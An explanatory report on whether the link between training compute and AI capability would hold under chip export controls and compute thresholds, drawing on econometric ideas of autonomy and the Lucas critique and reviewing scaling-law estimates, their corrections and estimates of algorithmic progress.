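# Which links between training compute and AI capability are structural, and which shift under policy

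## What does it mean for a compute-capability relationship to be structural?

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP (floating-point operations), used to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model. For over a decade, the models trained with the most compute have, on the whole, been among the most capable of their time, and governments now act on that pattern. The United States limits exports of advanced AI chips to China, expecting developers with less compute to build weaker models. Several laws put extra duties on developers whose training runs exceed a set number of operations. These thresholds make sense only if compute remains a fair guide to capability once a law attaches consequences to it.

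Economists call a relationship structural if it stays the same when a given policy changes the conditions under which people act. A reduced-form relationship, in the loose sense common in policy debates, is an observed association that mixes technology with people's choices, and it may shift when those choices do. Part of the observed relationship between training compute and AI capability reflects how neural networks learn, which export rules don't change, and part reflects what developers chose to do while chips were plentiful. Most of the evidence for the relationship comes from developers who could train on as many chips as they could afford. A developer that loses access to chips will probably change other things too. It may tune its software, look for better algorithms, train on the outputs of a rival's model or rent machines in another country.

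### Parameters, tokens and loss

A language model is a large mathematical function with N adjustable numbers, called parameters. It trains on text made up of D tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During pretraining, the first stage of training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to improve the predictions. The pretraining loss, L, is the model's average error on text it has not trained on, so lower is better.

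Training compute, C, follows from N and D almost by counting:

C ≈ 6ND

Processing one token takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2N operations for a model with N parameters. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about another 4N, for a total of 6N per token. Training a model with ten billion parameters on a trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²² operations. The approximation suits dense models, which use every parameter for every token.

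Researchers who train many models of different sizes find that the loss follows a simple formula quite closely:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the floor below which no model, however large, could push its loss, because text is partly unpredictable. The other two terms make up the reducible loss. A/N^α is the penalty for having too few parameters, and B/D^β is the penalty for having too little data. The scaling coefficients A and B set how large each penalty is to begin with, and the scaling exponents α and β set how fast it shrinks. If α were 0.3, for example, doubling the parameters would shrink the first penalty by about 19 per cent.

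Compute enters this formula only indirectly, when a developer divides a budget of C operations between a larger model and more text. For a given budget, loss is lowest when αA/N^α equals βB/D^β. If the developer keeps to that balance as the budget grows, reducible loss is proportional to C^(−αβ/(α+β)). With α and β both at 0.3, ten times the compute cuts reducible loss by 29 per cent.

Developers may depart from the balance because a smaller model costs less to run for each user. A company with many users may prefer a model a quarter of the size, trained on four times the text. This takes the same training compute, but with the same illustrative exponents the reducible loss is about 9 per cent higher, a level a balanced run would have reached with 57 per cent of the compute. The curve of loss against compute therefore depends on business decisions as well as on the properties of neural networks.

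### Autonomy

The Norwegian economist Ragnar Frisch drew this distinction by calling a relation confluent if it results from combining several others, and autonomous to the extent that it holds whatever happens to the others. Qin (2014), in *Inextricability of Autonomy and Confluence in Econometrics*, dates both concepts to around 1930. Bjerkholt and Dupont-Kieffer describe Frisch explaining "structural" and "confluent" relations to his colleague Jacob Marschak at a meeting in Oxford in 1936. In 1938 he applied the distinction to Jan Tinbergen's statistical equations for the business cycle, in a memorandum that Hendry and Morgan (1995) published as *Autonomy of Economic Relations*. Frisch admired the equations but denied that they tested any theory. He complained that Tinbergen had more or less taken for granted that a curve fitted to data is the same sort of thing as a relation in theory.

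Frisch's student Trygve Haavelmo worked the idea out in 1944, using a car as his example. Someone who drives on a flat, dry road can accurately measure how the car's top speed depends on the position of the accelerator. That is enough to drive at a chosen speed, but the driver learns nothing about the engine, and the relation may fail as soon as any working part changes. The laws of friction and thermodynamics still hold after the change. Haavelmo added that a confluent relation usually has less autonomy than the relations it combines, and never more. The curve of loss against compute is confluent. It combines the loss formula, the count C ≈ 6ND and the developer's rule for dividing the budget, so it can fail if any of the three does.

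A long record of good fit is weaker evidence of autonomy than it looks, because it shows only that a relation survived the changes that happened, while autonomy concerns all the changes that could happen. Haavelmo illustrated the danger with a model in which banks raise the interest rate whenever lending outruns saving. A higher rate holds prices down in this model, but while the banks follow this rule, the price level and the interest rate move in the same direction. Anyone who used that pattern to plan a different interest policy would get the sign of the rate's effect on prices wrong.

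Autonomy is also a matter of degree, and the degree depends on which possible changes are considered. In *Causal Parameters and Policy Analysis in Economics*, Heckman (1999) calls a relation policy invariant if the policy can change the quantities that enter the relation without changing the relation itself. A speaker in *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning* credited Tjalling Koopmans with a more practical reading, in which a relation is autonomous if an analyst can take it from one model and use it in another.

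A link between compute and capability is therefore structural only with respect to a particular intervention. In the loss formula, for example, a quota on chips changes how large an N and D a developer can use, but gives no obvious reason for α or β to change. A law that put much of the world's copyrighted text out of reach could change B and β, because they describe what a model learns from a particular body of text. The same formula could be structural for the quota and reduced-form for the copyright law. Measurements would have to establish whether real exponents are as steady as this suggests.

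### The Lucas critique

In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), the American economist Robert Lucas used the problem of autonomy to criticise the forecasting models that governments relied on to compare policies. Those models described next year's economy as a function of this year's economy, policy, random shocks and fixed parameters. Economists estimated the parameters from past data, then used the model to predict the effects of a proposed policy. Lucas objected that the parameters summarise how households and firms make decisions. Those decisions depend on the conditions they expect, including policy, so a change in policy will also change the parameters.

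His most famous case is the Phillips curve, the observed tendency of unemployment to be low, and output high, when inflation is high. The models of the day implied that a government could buy permanently lower unemployment with permanently higher inflation. Lucas imagined suppliers scattered over many separate markets, each of whom sees only the local price. A high price may mean that demand for the supplier's own good has risen, which is a reason to produce more. It may also mean that all prices have risen, which is no reason at all. Unable to tell, the supplier treats each price rise as partly one and partly the other. Adding up the suppliers gives

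output above trend = θβ × (price level − expected price level)

Here β (not the scaling exponent) measures how willing suppliers are to produce more now and less later. Lucas expected it to be fairly stable. The other factor, θ, equals τ²/(σ² + τ²), where τ² is the variance of prices between markets and σ² is the variance of the general price level around what people expected. Suppliers who have rarely seen the general price level jump will assume that most price rises are specific to their own market, and θ will be close to 1.

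Suppose the two variances are equal. Then θ is one half, and the measured slope is β/2. If the government tries to exploit the curve by varying demand more, and σ² triples as a result, θ falls to one quarter and the measured slope halves to β/4, although β has not changed. If the government instead holds inflation permanently higher, suppliers come to expect it, the bracket returns to zero on average, and the extra output disappears. An economist with data only from before the policy change would have seen a stable trade-off, with no statistical sign that it depended on policy.

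Lucas did not dispute that the models forecast well over a few quarters. Forecasters kept them accurate by refitting equations and by shifting an intercept whenever recent errors all ran in the same direction. He argued that this accuracy is no evidence that the models can predict the effects of a new policy. Similarly, a curve of AI capability against compute, refitted every year, could track new AI models closely and still predict the effects of a compute restriction poorly.

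People's expectations about a policy can matter as much as its size. Lucas gave the example of an investment tax credit, assuming a cost of capital of 14 per cent and depreciation of 15 per cent a year. Introducing a credit that firms expect to be temporary raises the amount of capital they want by about seven times as much as introducing one they believe is permanent, because the temporary credit gives them a reason to invest at once. If the credit is typically off for five years and on for one, the ratio is still about 4.5. Expectations could affect demand for chips in a similar way. A developer that expects export controls to tighten next year has a reason to stockpile now, while one that expects them to last a decade has a reason to redesign its training methods around weaker hardware. Data from one situation would be a poor guide to the other.

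Lucas's critique has limits that matter for AI. It assumes that a model consists of people's decision rules, which is true of how developers allocate chips but much less true of how loss responds to parameters and data. Lucas also conceded that some drift in an economic model's parameters has nothing to do with policy, such as drift caused by technological change. Algorithms improve every year with or without export controls, so a coefficient that changes after a restriction may not have changed because of it.

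Calling an equation structural does not make it structural. Qin attributes the disappearance of Frisch's two concepts from textbooks to the habit of treating any model that theory proposes as the correct structural one. Heckman, who is sympathetic to structural work, calls its empirical record "at best, mixed" and finds that economic data have yielded few stable structural parameters. The critique identifies a way for forecasts to fail, but how badly a particular forecast fails is an empirical question.

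### From chips to capability

Several steps separate a shipment of chips from a capable model, and a restriction can act on any of them. The first quantity is rated compute, which is the number of chips times their advertised operations per second times the running time. Ten thousand chips rated at 10¹⁵ operations per second could perform about 7.8 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days. Real training runs achieve less because chips spend some of the time idle, waiting for data, other chips or repairs. Utilisation is the share of the rated speed that a run achieves. At 40 per cent utilisation, the usable compute is about 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations.

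Training methods differ in how much performance they get from each operation. If a developer's recipe needs only a third of the compute that a reference recipe needs to reach the same performance, its compute-equivalent gain is 3, and its effective compute is three times 3.1 × 10²⁵, or about 9.3 × 10²⁵. Effective compute and the supply of data together determine the pretraining loss. Loss has some relation to performance on tasks people care about, such as writing working code, but it is an average over all kinds of text, so a particular skill need not improve whenever loss falls.

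Two further stages, post-training and inference, follow pretraining. Post-training includes instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, and reinforcement learning, which rewards it for successful answers. The finished model uses inference compute when it runs, and it can often solve harder problems if it uses more of that compute to reason. Developers can also improve a model through distillation, which trains a student model on the outputs of a stronger teacher model, so some of the student's ability comes from compute that another company paid for.

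Restrictions on compute come in four main kinds, and each leaves a developer different ways to respond.

| Restriction | What it limits directly | What a developer might change |
|---|---|---|
| Chip specifications | Speed, memory or connections of each chip | Buy more of the weaker chips; rewrite software to suit them |
| Chip quantity | How many chips a buyer can get | Raise utilisation; stockpile; give training a larger share of the chips |
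| Size of a training run | Operations that go into one model | Spend more on experiments, data, distillation or inference |
| Remote access | Renting chips that stay in another country | Change provider; train on a smaller stock at home |

These differences affect which past relationships are likely to hold. A quota on chips limits experiments as well as the final training run, so it may slow the search for better algorithms. A cap on the size of a run doesn't limit the experiments, and it makes better algorithms more valuable because they are one of the few ways left to improve a model at the cap. A forecaster who treated both policies simply as "less compute" would wrongly expect developers to respond to them in the same way.

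### A worked example

Suppose that a developer's capability, K, in points on some index, depends on its effective compute:

K = a + b(log C + log M)

C is training compute, M is the efficiency of the developer's methods (its compute-equivalent gain), and the logarithms are to base 10. Let b be 10, so that ten times the compute, with the same methods, adds 10 points. Efficiency is not random across developers, however. Suppose it follows

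log M = g·log C + noise

where g describes how efficiency goes together with compute. If g is 0.2, a developer with ten times the compute also has methods about 1.6 times as efficient, perhaps because it can run more experiments. Substituting the second equation into the first gives

K = a + b(1 + g)·log C + b·noise

An analyst who regresses K on log C without data on M will find a slope of b(1 + g), or 12 points per tenfold increase in compute instead of 10, provided the noise is uncorrelated with compute. The slope describes the data correctly, but it is a confluent quantity that combines a technical parameter, b, with a pattern of behaviour, g, much as the slope of Lucas's Phillips curve combined β with θ.

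Suppose a restriction then leads developers with few chips to work harder on efficiency than those with many. If g becomes −0.3, a developer with a tenth of the compute has methods about twice as efficient. The regression now gives 10 × (1 − 0.3) = 7, even though the effect of compute, b, is still 10.

Suppose a forecaster uses the slope of 12, estimated before the restriction, to predict that a tenfold cut in compute will cost one developer 12 points. If the developer doubles its efficiency in response, it loses only 7. The forecast overstates the loss by 5 points, and for a hundredfold cut by 10. The error grows if the forecaster works backwards from a goal. Keeping a rival 24 points lower would take a hundredfold cut at the old slope, but about a 2,700-fold cut at a slope of 7.

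After the restriction, the slope falls from 12 to 7, but any of these developers would still gain 10 points from ten times the chips if its methods stayed the same. It would therefore also be wrong to conclude from the lower slope that compute now matters less.

The loss of 7 points and the figure of 10 are both causal effects, but Heckman's account of causal effects distinguishes them by what they hold constant. The 10 is the direct effect of compute with efficiency fixed, and the 7 is the total effect once developers have adjusted. A government deciding on a restriction mostly wants the total effect, but the data from before the restriction do not contain it, because developers had not yet had to adjust. Those data do not even determine b, since a slope of 12 fits b = 10 with g = 0.2, b = 12 with g = 0, and b = 8 with g = 0.5 equally well. Econometricians call this an identification problem,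 and more data of the same kind will not solve it. The analyst needs either a direct measure of efficiency or some event that changed compute but not efficiency.

In the example, g falls, so the restriction has less effect than forecast, but theory alone does not determine whether g falls or rises. If developers find better algorithms mainly by running large experiments, a chip shortage will also leave restricted developers further behind on efficiency, and g will rise. At g = 0.5, a tenfold cut in compute lowers capability by 15 points, more than the old slope predicts.

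Holding b at 10 is also open to question, because it assumes that the restriction affects none of the factors that link effective compute to a score on the index. These factors are the scaling exponents, the supply of text, the step from loss to task performance, and whatever post-training adds.

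## Do pretraining scaling exponents stay the same across architectures, data and laboratories?

Published estimates of how fast loss falls as training compute grows differ by a factor of three. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI reported that loss is proportional to C^(−0.057). Two years later Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 models and fitted a formula in which reducible loss is proportional to C^(−0.155), and a 2024 refit of their runs gives C^(−0.178). Most of the gap comes from how the teams counted parameters, trained small models and fitted curves. If it came from the laboratories' architectures or data, forecasters could infer little about one company from an exponent measured at another, with or without export controls.

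### Why Kaplan and Hoffmann disagreed

The teams also gave different advice on dividing a compute budget. Kaplan's team found that the best model size grows as C^0.73, while Hoffmann's team found that it grows as C^0.5, so that parameters and tokens grow in proportion. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) notes that Kaplan's rule influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models. Hoffmann's team then trained Chinchilla, a model with about 70 billion parameters that outperformed larger models with a similar compute budget. The observed link between compute and capability changed because developers adopted a different rule of thumb for dividing compute, not because neural networks learned differently.

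Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, traced much of the disagreement to how parameters were counted. A language model has a table, called an embedding, that turns each token into a list of numbers, and Kaplan's team left the table's parameters out of the count. This hardly matters for a model with many billions of parameters, but Kaplan's models ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, and in a model with about ten million other parameters the embedding makes up roughly half the total. When Pearce and Song generated artificial training curves from Hoffmann's formula, using Kaplan's range of sizes and way of counting, the exponent for model size came out at 0.74 to 0.78. They then trained five tiny models and got an exponent of 0.49 when they counted every parameter and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings.

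Kaplan's formula for loss also has no floor, the term E in L = E + kC^(−γ). When there is a floor, the slope of log L against log C is −γ(L − E)/L, which is −γ multiplied by the reducible share of the loss. With γ at 0.178 and a third of the loss reducible, a curve fitted without a floor would have an exponent of about 0.06. Pearce and Song's simulation, which combined the missing floor with Kaplan's counting and model sizes, gave 0.066 to 0.069.

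Porian and colleagues took the experimental route. They reproduced Kaplan's result and then removed its causes one at a time, analysing over 900 training runs on two collections of web text. Besides the counting problem, they found that Kaplan's warm-up was too long for small models. Warm-up is the opening stretch of training, in which the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) rises gradually. Some of the small models reached their best use of compute before the warm-up had even ended. The exponent for model size fell at every step:

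| Training set-up | OpenWebText2 | RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's set-up | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Also count the output layer's compute | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Also shorten the warm-up | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Also lower the learning rate over each run | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Tune batch size, learning rate and optimizer instead, with no lowering | 0.52 | 0.50 |

Results were nearly the same on both text datasets throughout, but the effect of the errors in the training recipe depended strongly on scale. Shortening the warm-up and tuning the training settings each cut the loss of the runs that used the least compute by up to 0.5 nats (the usual unit of loss) per token, but barely helped the runs that used the most. When researchers can train only a limited range of models, an error whose effect shrinks with scale looks like a different exponent.

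Hoffmann's exponents needed correcting as well. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered 245 of the runs from a published chart, reading size and compute from each dot's position and loss from its colour. Refitting Hoffmann's formula without five outliers gave α = 0.348 for model size, β = 0.366 for data and a loss floor of 1.82, compared with the original values of about 0.339, 0.285 and 1.69. The original fit had stopped too early because the software averaged the errors over runs instead of adding them up. The early stop also produced a confidence interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent relating optimal model size to compute, a precision that would have required about 600,000 training runs. The refitted formula gives an optimal ratio of around 20 tokens per parameter, which Hoffmann's team actually used for Chinchilla, while the original formula gives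 around 70.

Laboratories also use different tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens. When tokens are longer, each prediction covers more text and is therefore more uncertain. If a tokenizer lengthens all tokens by about the same factor, the loss per token rises and the token count falls, each by a constant factor. This changes E, A and B but not α and β. Exponents are therefore easier to compare between laboratories than levels of loss.

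One disagreement remains after these corrections. With tuned training, Porian and colleagues put the exponent of reducible loss against compute at about 0.1, well below the range of 0.155 to 0.178. Their fit correctly predicted the loss of a further run of about 8 × 10¹⁹ operations, so it describes their recipe well over that range, but that run used only about a seven-thousandth of Chinchilla's compute. The tuned runs also kept the learning rate constant. In other runs, the team lowered it during training, which helped more at larger compute and appeared to make loss fall faster as compute grew. Some of the remaining gap may therefore come from the recipe, though nobody has shown that all of it does.

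### Newer fits

Later work has mostly upheld Hoffmann's advice on how to divide compute between model size and training data. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) perturbed the method and its results in various ways and found the advice robust. The separate exponents α and β are harder to estimate, especially from the models that companies release.

*Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) explains why. Suppose that every run uses the same number of tokens per parameter, D = kN. The loss formula becomes

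L = E + A/N^α + (B/k^β)/N^β

When developers all follow the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, both penalties depend on N alone. If α and β are close, many combinations of the constants then produce almost the same curve, so the data can't reliably identify the right one. In these experiments, Hoffmann's formula, fitted to runs of this kind, reached an average R² of only 0.78 on runs with other ratios, and Kaplan's reached 0.50. This matters if a restriction pushes one of the developers to a different ratio.

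The choice of formula causes a similar problem. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a formula that couples the parameter and data terms, and compares it with Hoffmann's on Farseer, a published family of models trained over a wide grid of sizes and token counts. Both formulas fit the full grid almost perfectly, with R² of 0.998 and 0.995. But the new formula's error is about a third of Hoffmann's when extrapolating to larger models, and less than half when extrapolating to more data. Far outside the fitted range, the two do about equally well. Quite different models can describe the same data about equally well, which the statistician Leo Breiman called the Rashomon effect, a term used in the title of *Ambiguous Fits* (2026).

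*Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Jaini and colleagues, 2026) goes further and drops the single exponent. Its formula joins several power laws smoothly, so the exponent can change along the curve, and the paper reports considerably more accurate extrapolation than older formulas achieve. However, the fitted cases vary widely and include tasks absent from pretraining, data repeated until the model overfits, and badly chosen learning rates. All of these can change the exponent, so a change in one of these cases is weak evidence that the exponent also changes for the pretraining loss of a well-tuned language model.

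### Exponents from power laws in the data

Whether an exponent should stay the same under a restriction depends partly on what determines it. The older explanation starts from the training data. Eric Michaud and colleagues, in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023), treat a language model as learning many separate skills, the most useful first. Suppose text requires the k-th most common skill with a frequency proportional to k^(−(1+s)). A model that has learned the n most common skills still makes errors on the rest. Adding up the frequencies of those remaining skills gives a reducible loss roughly proportional to n^(−s).

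If a model with twice the parameters has room for twice as many skills, then α = s. The data exponent follows if learning a skill takes some minimum number of examples. The n-th skill appears about D × n^(−(1+s)) times in D tokens, so the number of skills a model can learn grows as D^(1/(1+s)), and β = s/(1+s). *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Yasaman Bahri and colleagues, 2024) reaches a related result using directions of variation in the data instead of skills. There, the exponent depends on how quickly the variance falls from the main directions to the minor ones.

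On this account, the exponents depend on the training text, so a copyright law or a switch to synthetic data could change them, but a chip quota could not.

The simple version predicts that if α is 0.348, β should be about 0.26. Hoffmann's original β of 0.285 is fairly close, but the corrected value of 0.366, with a standard error of 0.02, is far off. A fault in the fitting software had made the theory seem to match the data better than it did. More elaborate versions may avoid this problem, but they face another. According to *Neural Scaling Universality* (Liu and Gore, 2026), the statistics of language imply a data exponent of 0.14 to 0.19, which matches the early part of training. Later in training, the loss falls more steeply, with an exponent near 1/3.

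### Exponents fixed by the network

Liu and Gore, physicists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, offer a rival explanation in which the exponents hardly depend on the data at all. Three mechanisms each contribute one term to the loss:

L = c_τ/τ^(1/3) + c_m/m + c_ℓ/ℓ + L₀

Here τ is training time (the sum of the learning rates over all steps), m is the model's width, ℓ is its number of layers, and L₀ is the floor.

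The τ term comes from softmax, the function that turns a model's scores for the possible next tokens into probabilities. When one token is much likelier than the rest, the model has to push the scores far apart, and the training signal weakens as its predictions improve. Liu and Gore derive an exponent of 1/3 from this slowdown. The width term comes from superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has dimensions. The features interfere with one another, and the resulting error shrinks in proportion to 1/m. The depth term reflects evidence that most layers make similar small corrections instead of building on one another. Averaging the errors of ℓ such layers gives an error proportional to 1/ℓ. If the layers instead traced out one smooth transformation in small steps, the error would fall as 1/ℓ³.

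The three mechanisms fix the familiar exponents, so data, architecture and training settings change only the coefficients. A large model of width m and depth ℓ has about 12m²ℓ parameters. For a fixed number of parameters N, loss is lowest when width and depth grow in proportion, so each grows as N^(1/3) and their combined penalty falls as N^(−1/3). If a model sees each token once and developers tune the training settings well, training time grows in proportion to the number of tokens D, and the penalty from limited training time falls as D^(−1/3). With both exponents, α and β, at 1/3, the best division of compute C makes reducible loss proportional to C^(−1/6).

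Liu and Gore tested this on three families of models. One is Pythia, which has eight models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. They left the time exponent free when fitting four of these models and got values from 0.31 to 0.37. For the width and depth terms, they fitted three constants to only six models, and they concede that this part is less conclusive.

The Chinchilla runs give a better test of width and depth. With the exponents left free in the fit, they were 0.87 ± 0.06 for width, 0.97 ± 0.20 for depth and 0.34 ± 0.01 for data. The Farseer runs gave 0.30 ± 0.01 for parameters and 0.349 ± 0.009 for data. Liu and Gore call these results broadly consistent with the theory. That is a fair description, but the width exponent is about two standard errors from the predicted 1, and Farseer's parameter exponent is more than three from the predicted 1/3. There is good evidence for an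 exponent close to a third in every family, but not for one of exactly a third.

The tests of the compute exponent are weaker evidence than their close fits suggest. With the exponent fixed at 1/6, the fitted curve has an R² of 0.9995 on Chinchilla and 0.9953 on Farseer. But Liu and Gore located the best model at each compute level using a formula with exponents already set to 1/3, and they let the fit adjust the floor. They also dropped 10 of the 245 Chinchilla runs and 80 of the 404 Farseer runs as undertrained, choosing each cutoff to make the fitted constants as precise as possible. Some exclusion is reasonable because the theory applies only to well-trained models, but it also removes the runs most likely to deviate from the predicted curve. The compute-optimal points reach only about 6 × 10²¹ operations, far below a modern frontier run.

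The exponent of 0.1 from Porian and colleagues does not fit 1/6. Liu and Gore suggest a way to reconcile the two theories that might also explain this mismatch. In their account, the exponents depend on the data early in training, while predictions are still spread over many tokens, and the fixed exponents apply later. Porian's small models could be partly in the early regime, but nobody has yet tested that explanation on them.

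The idea that improvements change coefficients but not exponents predates this theory. In 2017 Joel Hestness and colleagues at Baidu found that better models for translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech shifted the error curve without changing its slope, although the slope differed between tasks. In 2022 Yamini Bansal and colleagues found that varying the architecture of translation models and the noise in their training text hardly changed the data exponents, but replacing human translations with machine-made ones made the exponent significantly worse.

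Larger changes of architecture may affect the exponent more. LSTMs, an older kind of recurrent network, seem to scale with a different exponent from transformers, the design behind today's language models. Porian and colleagues also cite work on a simpler kind of network, the multilayer perceptron, whose best size grows as C^0.35 instead of C^0.5. Sengupta, Goel and Chakraborty (2025) surveyed more than 50 papers in *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law?* and concluded that the laws do not always generalise across architectures and training strategies. The models they list as often deviating include those that use only some of their parameters for each token and those that look facts up in an external store.

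### Optimizers and data pruning

An optimizer is the algorithm that adjusts a model's parameters after each batch of data. If a better optimizer changed the exponent, its advantage would grow with scale. Ramani and Jain (2026), in *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws*, found that the optimizer did change the exponent in a very simple network, where the hidden layer has fixed random weights and training adjusts only the output layer. They compared five optimizers on models with 25 to 5,000 trainable parameters. On artificial data whose variance falls off about as fast as that of language, plain gradient descent gave an exponent of 0.12 and the strongest method, the full natural gradient, gave 0.31.

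Gradient descent quickly learns the directions in which the data varies most but is very slow to learn those in which it varies little, so much of a larger model's extra capacity goes unused. The stronger optimizers rescale the adjustments so that the model learns those directions too. Their advantage was small when the data varied almost equally in all directions, as this explanation implies. However, no laboratory trains language models with plain gradient descent, so it is fairer to compare the stand-ins for AdamW, long the standard optimizer for language models, and the newer Muon. The gap between them is still large, with AdamW's stand-in at 0.16 ± 0.07 and Muon's at 0.31 ± 0.03.

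There are good reasons to doubt that the result carries over to language models. The simple network cannot learn new internal features, whereas practical networks often operate far from this "lazy" regime because their internal representations adapt during training (Lavie, Levi and Kahn, 2026, *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*). The experiment also stopped gradient descent after 2,000 steps but solved directly for the natural gradient's answer, so some of the gap may reflect unfinished training.

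Experiments on real language models suggest otherwise. Ramani and Jain themselves cite three studies comparing Muon with AdamW. In one, Muon matched AdamW with 52 per cent of the compute. In another, Muon's advantage held at about 1.4 times between 190 million and 1.4 billion parameters. In the third, it shrank from about 1.4 times to 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters. A better exponent would make the advantage grow with scale, so the evidence so far fits a better coefficient, possibly one whose benefit fades with scale.

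Careful data selection might also improve the exponent. *Beyond Neural Scaling Laws* (Sorscher et al., 2022) showed in theory that if developers could rank training examples by usefulness and keep only the best, error could fall faster than any power law in dataset size. The paper also found faster-than-power-law improvement in some image classifiers. The result depends on a good ranking and concerns the number of examples kept, so it does not establish a new exponent for language-model loss against compute.

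### A tenfold cut in compute

The exponent determines how much a compute cut costs if nothing else changes. At 1/6, a tenfold cut multiplies reducible loss by 10^(1/6), a rise of 47 per cent. At 0.093, slightly below the rounded figure from Porian and colleagues, the rise is only 24 per cent. The other estimates lie within or near this range:

| Estimate | α (parameters) | β (tokens) | Exponent for compute | Rise in reducible loss after a tenfold cut |
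|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann's original fit | 0.339 | 0.285 | 0.155 | 43% |
| Refit by Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.348 | 0.366 | 0.178 | 51% |
| Farseer, free fit by Liu and Gore | 0.30 | 0.349 | 0.161 | 45% |
| Theory of Liu and Gore | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 47% |
| Porian and colleagues | – | – | about 0.1 | about 26% |

These percentages are not fully comparable, because each fit has a different floor and therefore a different amount of reducible loss. For a developer who optimally allocates Chinchilla's budget of 5.88 × 10²³ operations, Hoffmann's original formula predicts that a tenfold cut raises reducible loss from 0.224 to 0.320, an increase of 0.096. The refit predicts a rise from 0.157 to 0.236, an increase of 0.080. The original formula therefore predicts the larger increase in actual loss, even though it has the lower exponent. A forecaster who takes the exponent from one paper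 and the floor from another could easily misjudge the effect of a restriction.

A developer can also offset a cut in compute by lowering the coefficient in its scaling law. Making up for a tenfold loss of compute takes a coefficient 32 per cent lower if the exponent is 1/6, and 21 per cent lower if it is 0.1. Small improvements can therefore replace a lot of compute. A 10 per cent reduction in the coefficient has the same effect as 1.9 times the compute at an exponent of 1/6, and 2.9 times at 0.1.

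### What a restriction could change

A chip restriction can affect the coefficients in many ways. A developer short of compute has more reason to tune its learning rates and batch sizes, filter its text and adjust the shape of its models. Some of this work takes little compute. Porian and colleagues estimate that they could have found similar training settings with about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations, roughly a forty-thousandth of Chinchilla's training compute. But a shortage of compute for experiments could make the coefficients worse.

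The exponents are much harder for policy to change. Across three families of transformers from different developers, the parameter and data exponents stay between about 0.30 and 0.37 once researchers correct the known errors, and neither theory gives a reason why a chip shortage would change them. A restriction could change them only by pushing developers to a different class of model. Liu and Gore expect even mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, to keep the same exponents, but have not tested this.

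Scarce compute may discourage developers from switching to a new class of model. Suppose the new class has a better scaling exponent than transformers but a worse coefficient, so that its loss is higher until compute reaches some large amount. A developer kept below that amount by a restriction would do better to stay with transformers, while an unrestricted rival could switch and gain more from every further increase in compute.

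## Do algorithmic efficiency gains depend on having compute?

Better methods can make up for missing chips only if they work at the scale a restricted developer can still afford. Researchers usually report the compute-equivalent gain as a single number, which hides this condition. The gain can differ between small and large runs, so it is really a function of compute. Let G(C) be the number of times more compute an old method would need to match a run of C operations with the new one. If the old method's reducible loss is a·C^(−p) and the new method's is b·C^(−q), then

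G(C) = (a/b)^(1/p) × C^(q/p − 1)

The efficiency gain is the same at every scale if the old and new methods have equal scaling exponents. If the new method has the better exponent, the gain grows with compute, so a developer who loses chips also loses part of the gain.

### The estimate of 22,000

Later studies of algorithmic progress mostly start from an estimate in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* modifies Hoffmann's loss formula so that each parameter and each token counts for more over time, growing at a constant percentage rate. Fitted to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, the formula implied that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months. Extrapolating from 2014 to 2023, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues concluded that methods had become about 22,000 times as efficient.

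That total is very uncertain. The confidence interval for the halving time runs from about 5 to 14 months, which over nine years would mean a gain of anywhere from about 3 million-fold down to 200-fold. Ho and colleagues call the extrapolation naive and note that their data contain no gain as large as 10,000-fold. Their preferred formula also assumes that a year of progress multiplies efficiency by the same factor at every scale, but versions with changing exponents predicted held-out models almost as well.

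Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, objected that developers choose how much compute and data to use after seeing how good their methods are. If the developers with the best methods in a given year also use the most data, the regression attributes some of the methods' effect to data and understates algorithmic progress. If developers with better methods use less data, the regression overstates progress. In simulations with a true rate of 45 per cent a year, a correlation of 0.5 between data and efficiency produced an estimate of 16.5 per cent, and −0.5 produced 93 per cent.

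Some evidence suggests that estimates of algorithmic progress are too high. Controlled experiments give a data exponent of about 0.37, but Ho's regression gives about 0.04. If selection explained the whole difference, the estimated annual rate of progress would be about nine times too high. Because progress compounds, dividing the rate by nine would reduce the full estimated gain from 22,000-fold to about 3-fold, which is less than experiments on a handful of improvements have found. Selection therefore probably explains only part of the difference, and Whitfill presents the factor of nine as only a first pass.

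Whitfill suggests looking for an event that changed how much compute developers had but not how good their methods were. Export controls might be such an event, unless a shortage of chips makes developers search harder for efficiency.

### Rebuilding the total from experiments

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tries to account for the 22,000-fold efficiency gain one improvement at a time. It starts with ablations, experiments that swap out one component of a model and measure how much more compute the altered model needs to reach the same loss. On a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, the largest gain was a factor of 1.87, from moving normalisation (a step that keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range) to an earlier point in each layer. Replacing plain gradient descent with the AdamW optimizer gave a factor of 1.67,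 a newer way of encoding word order gave 1.44, and a newer activation function gave 1.17.

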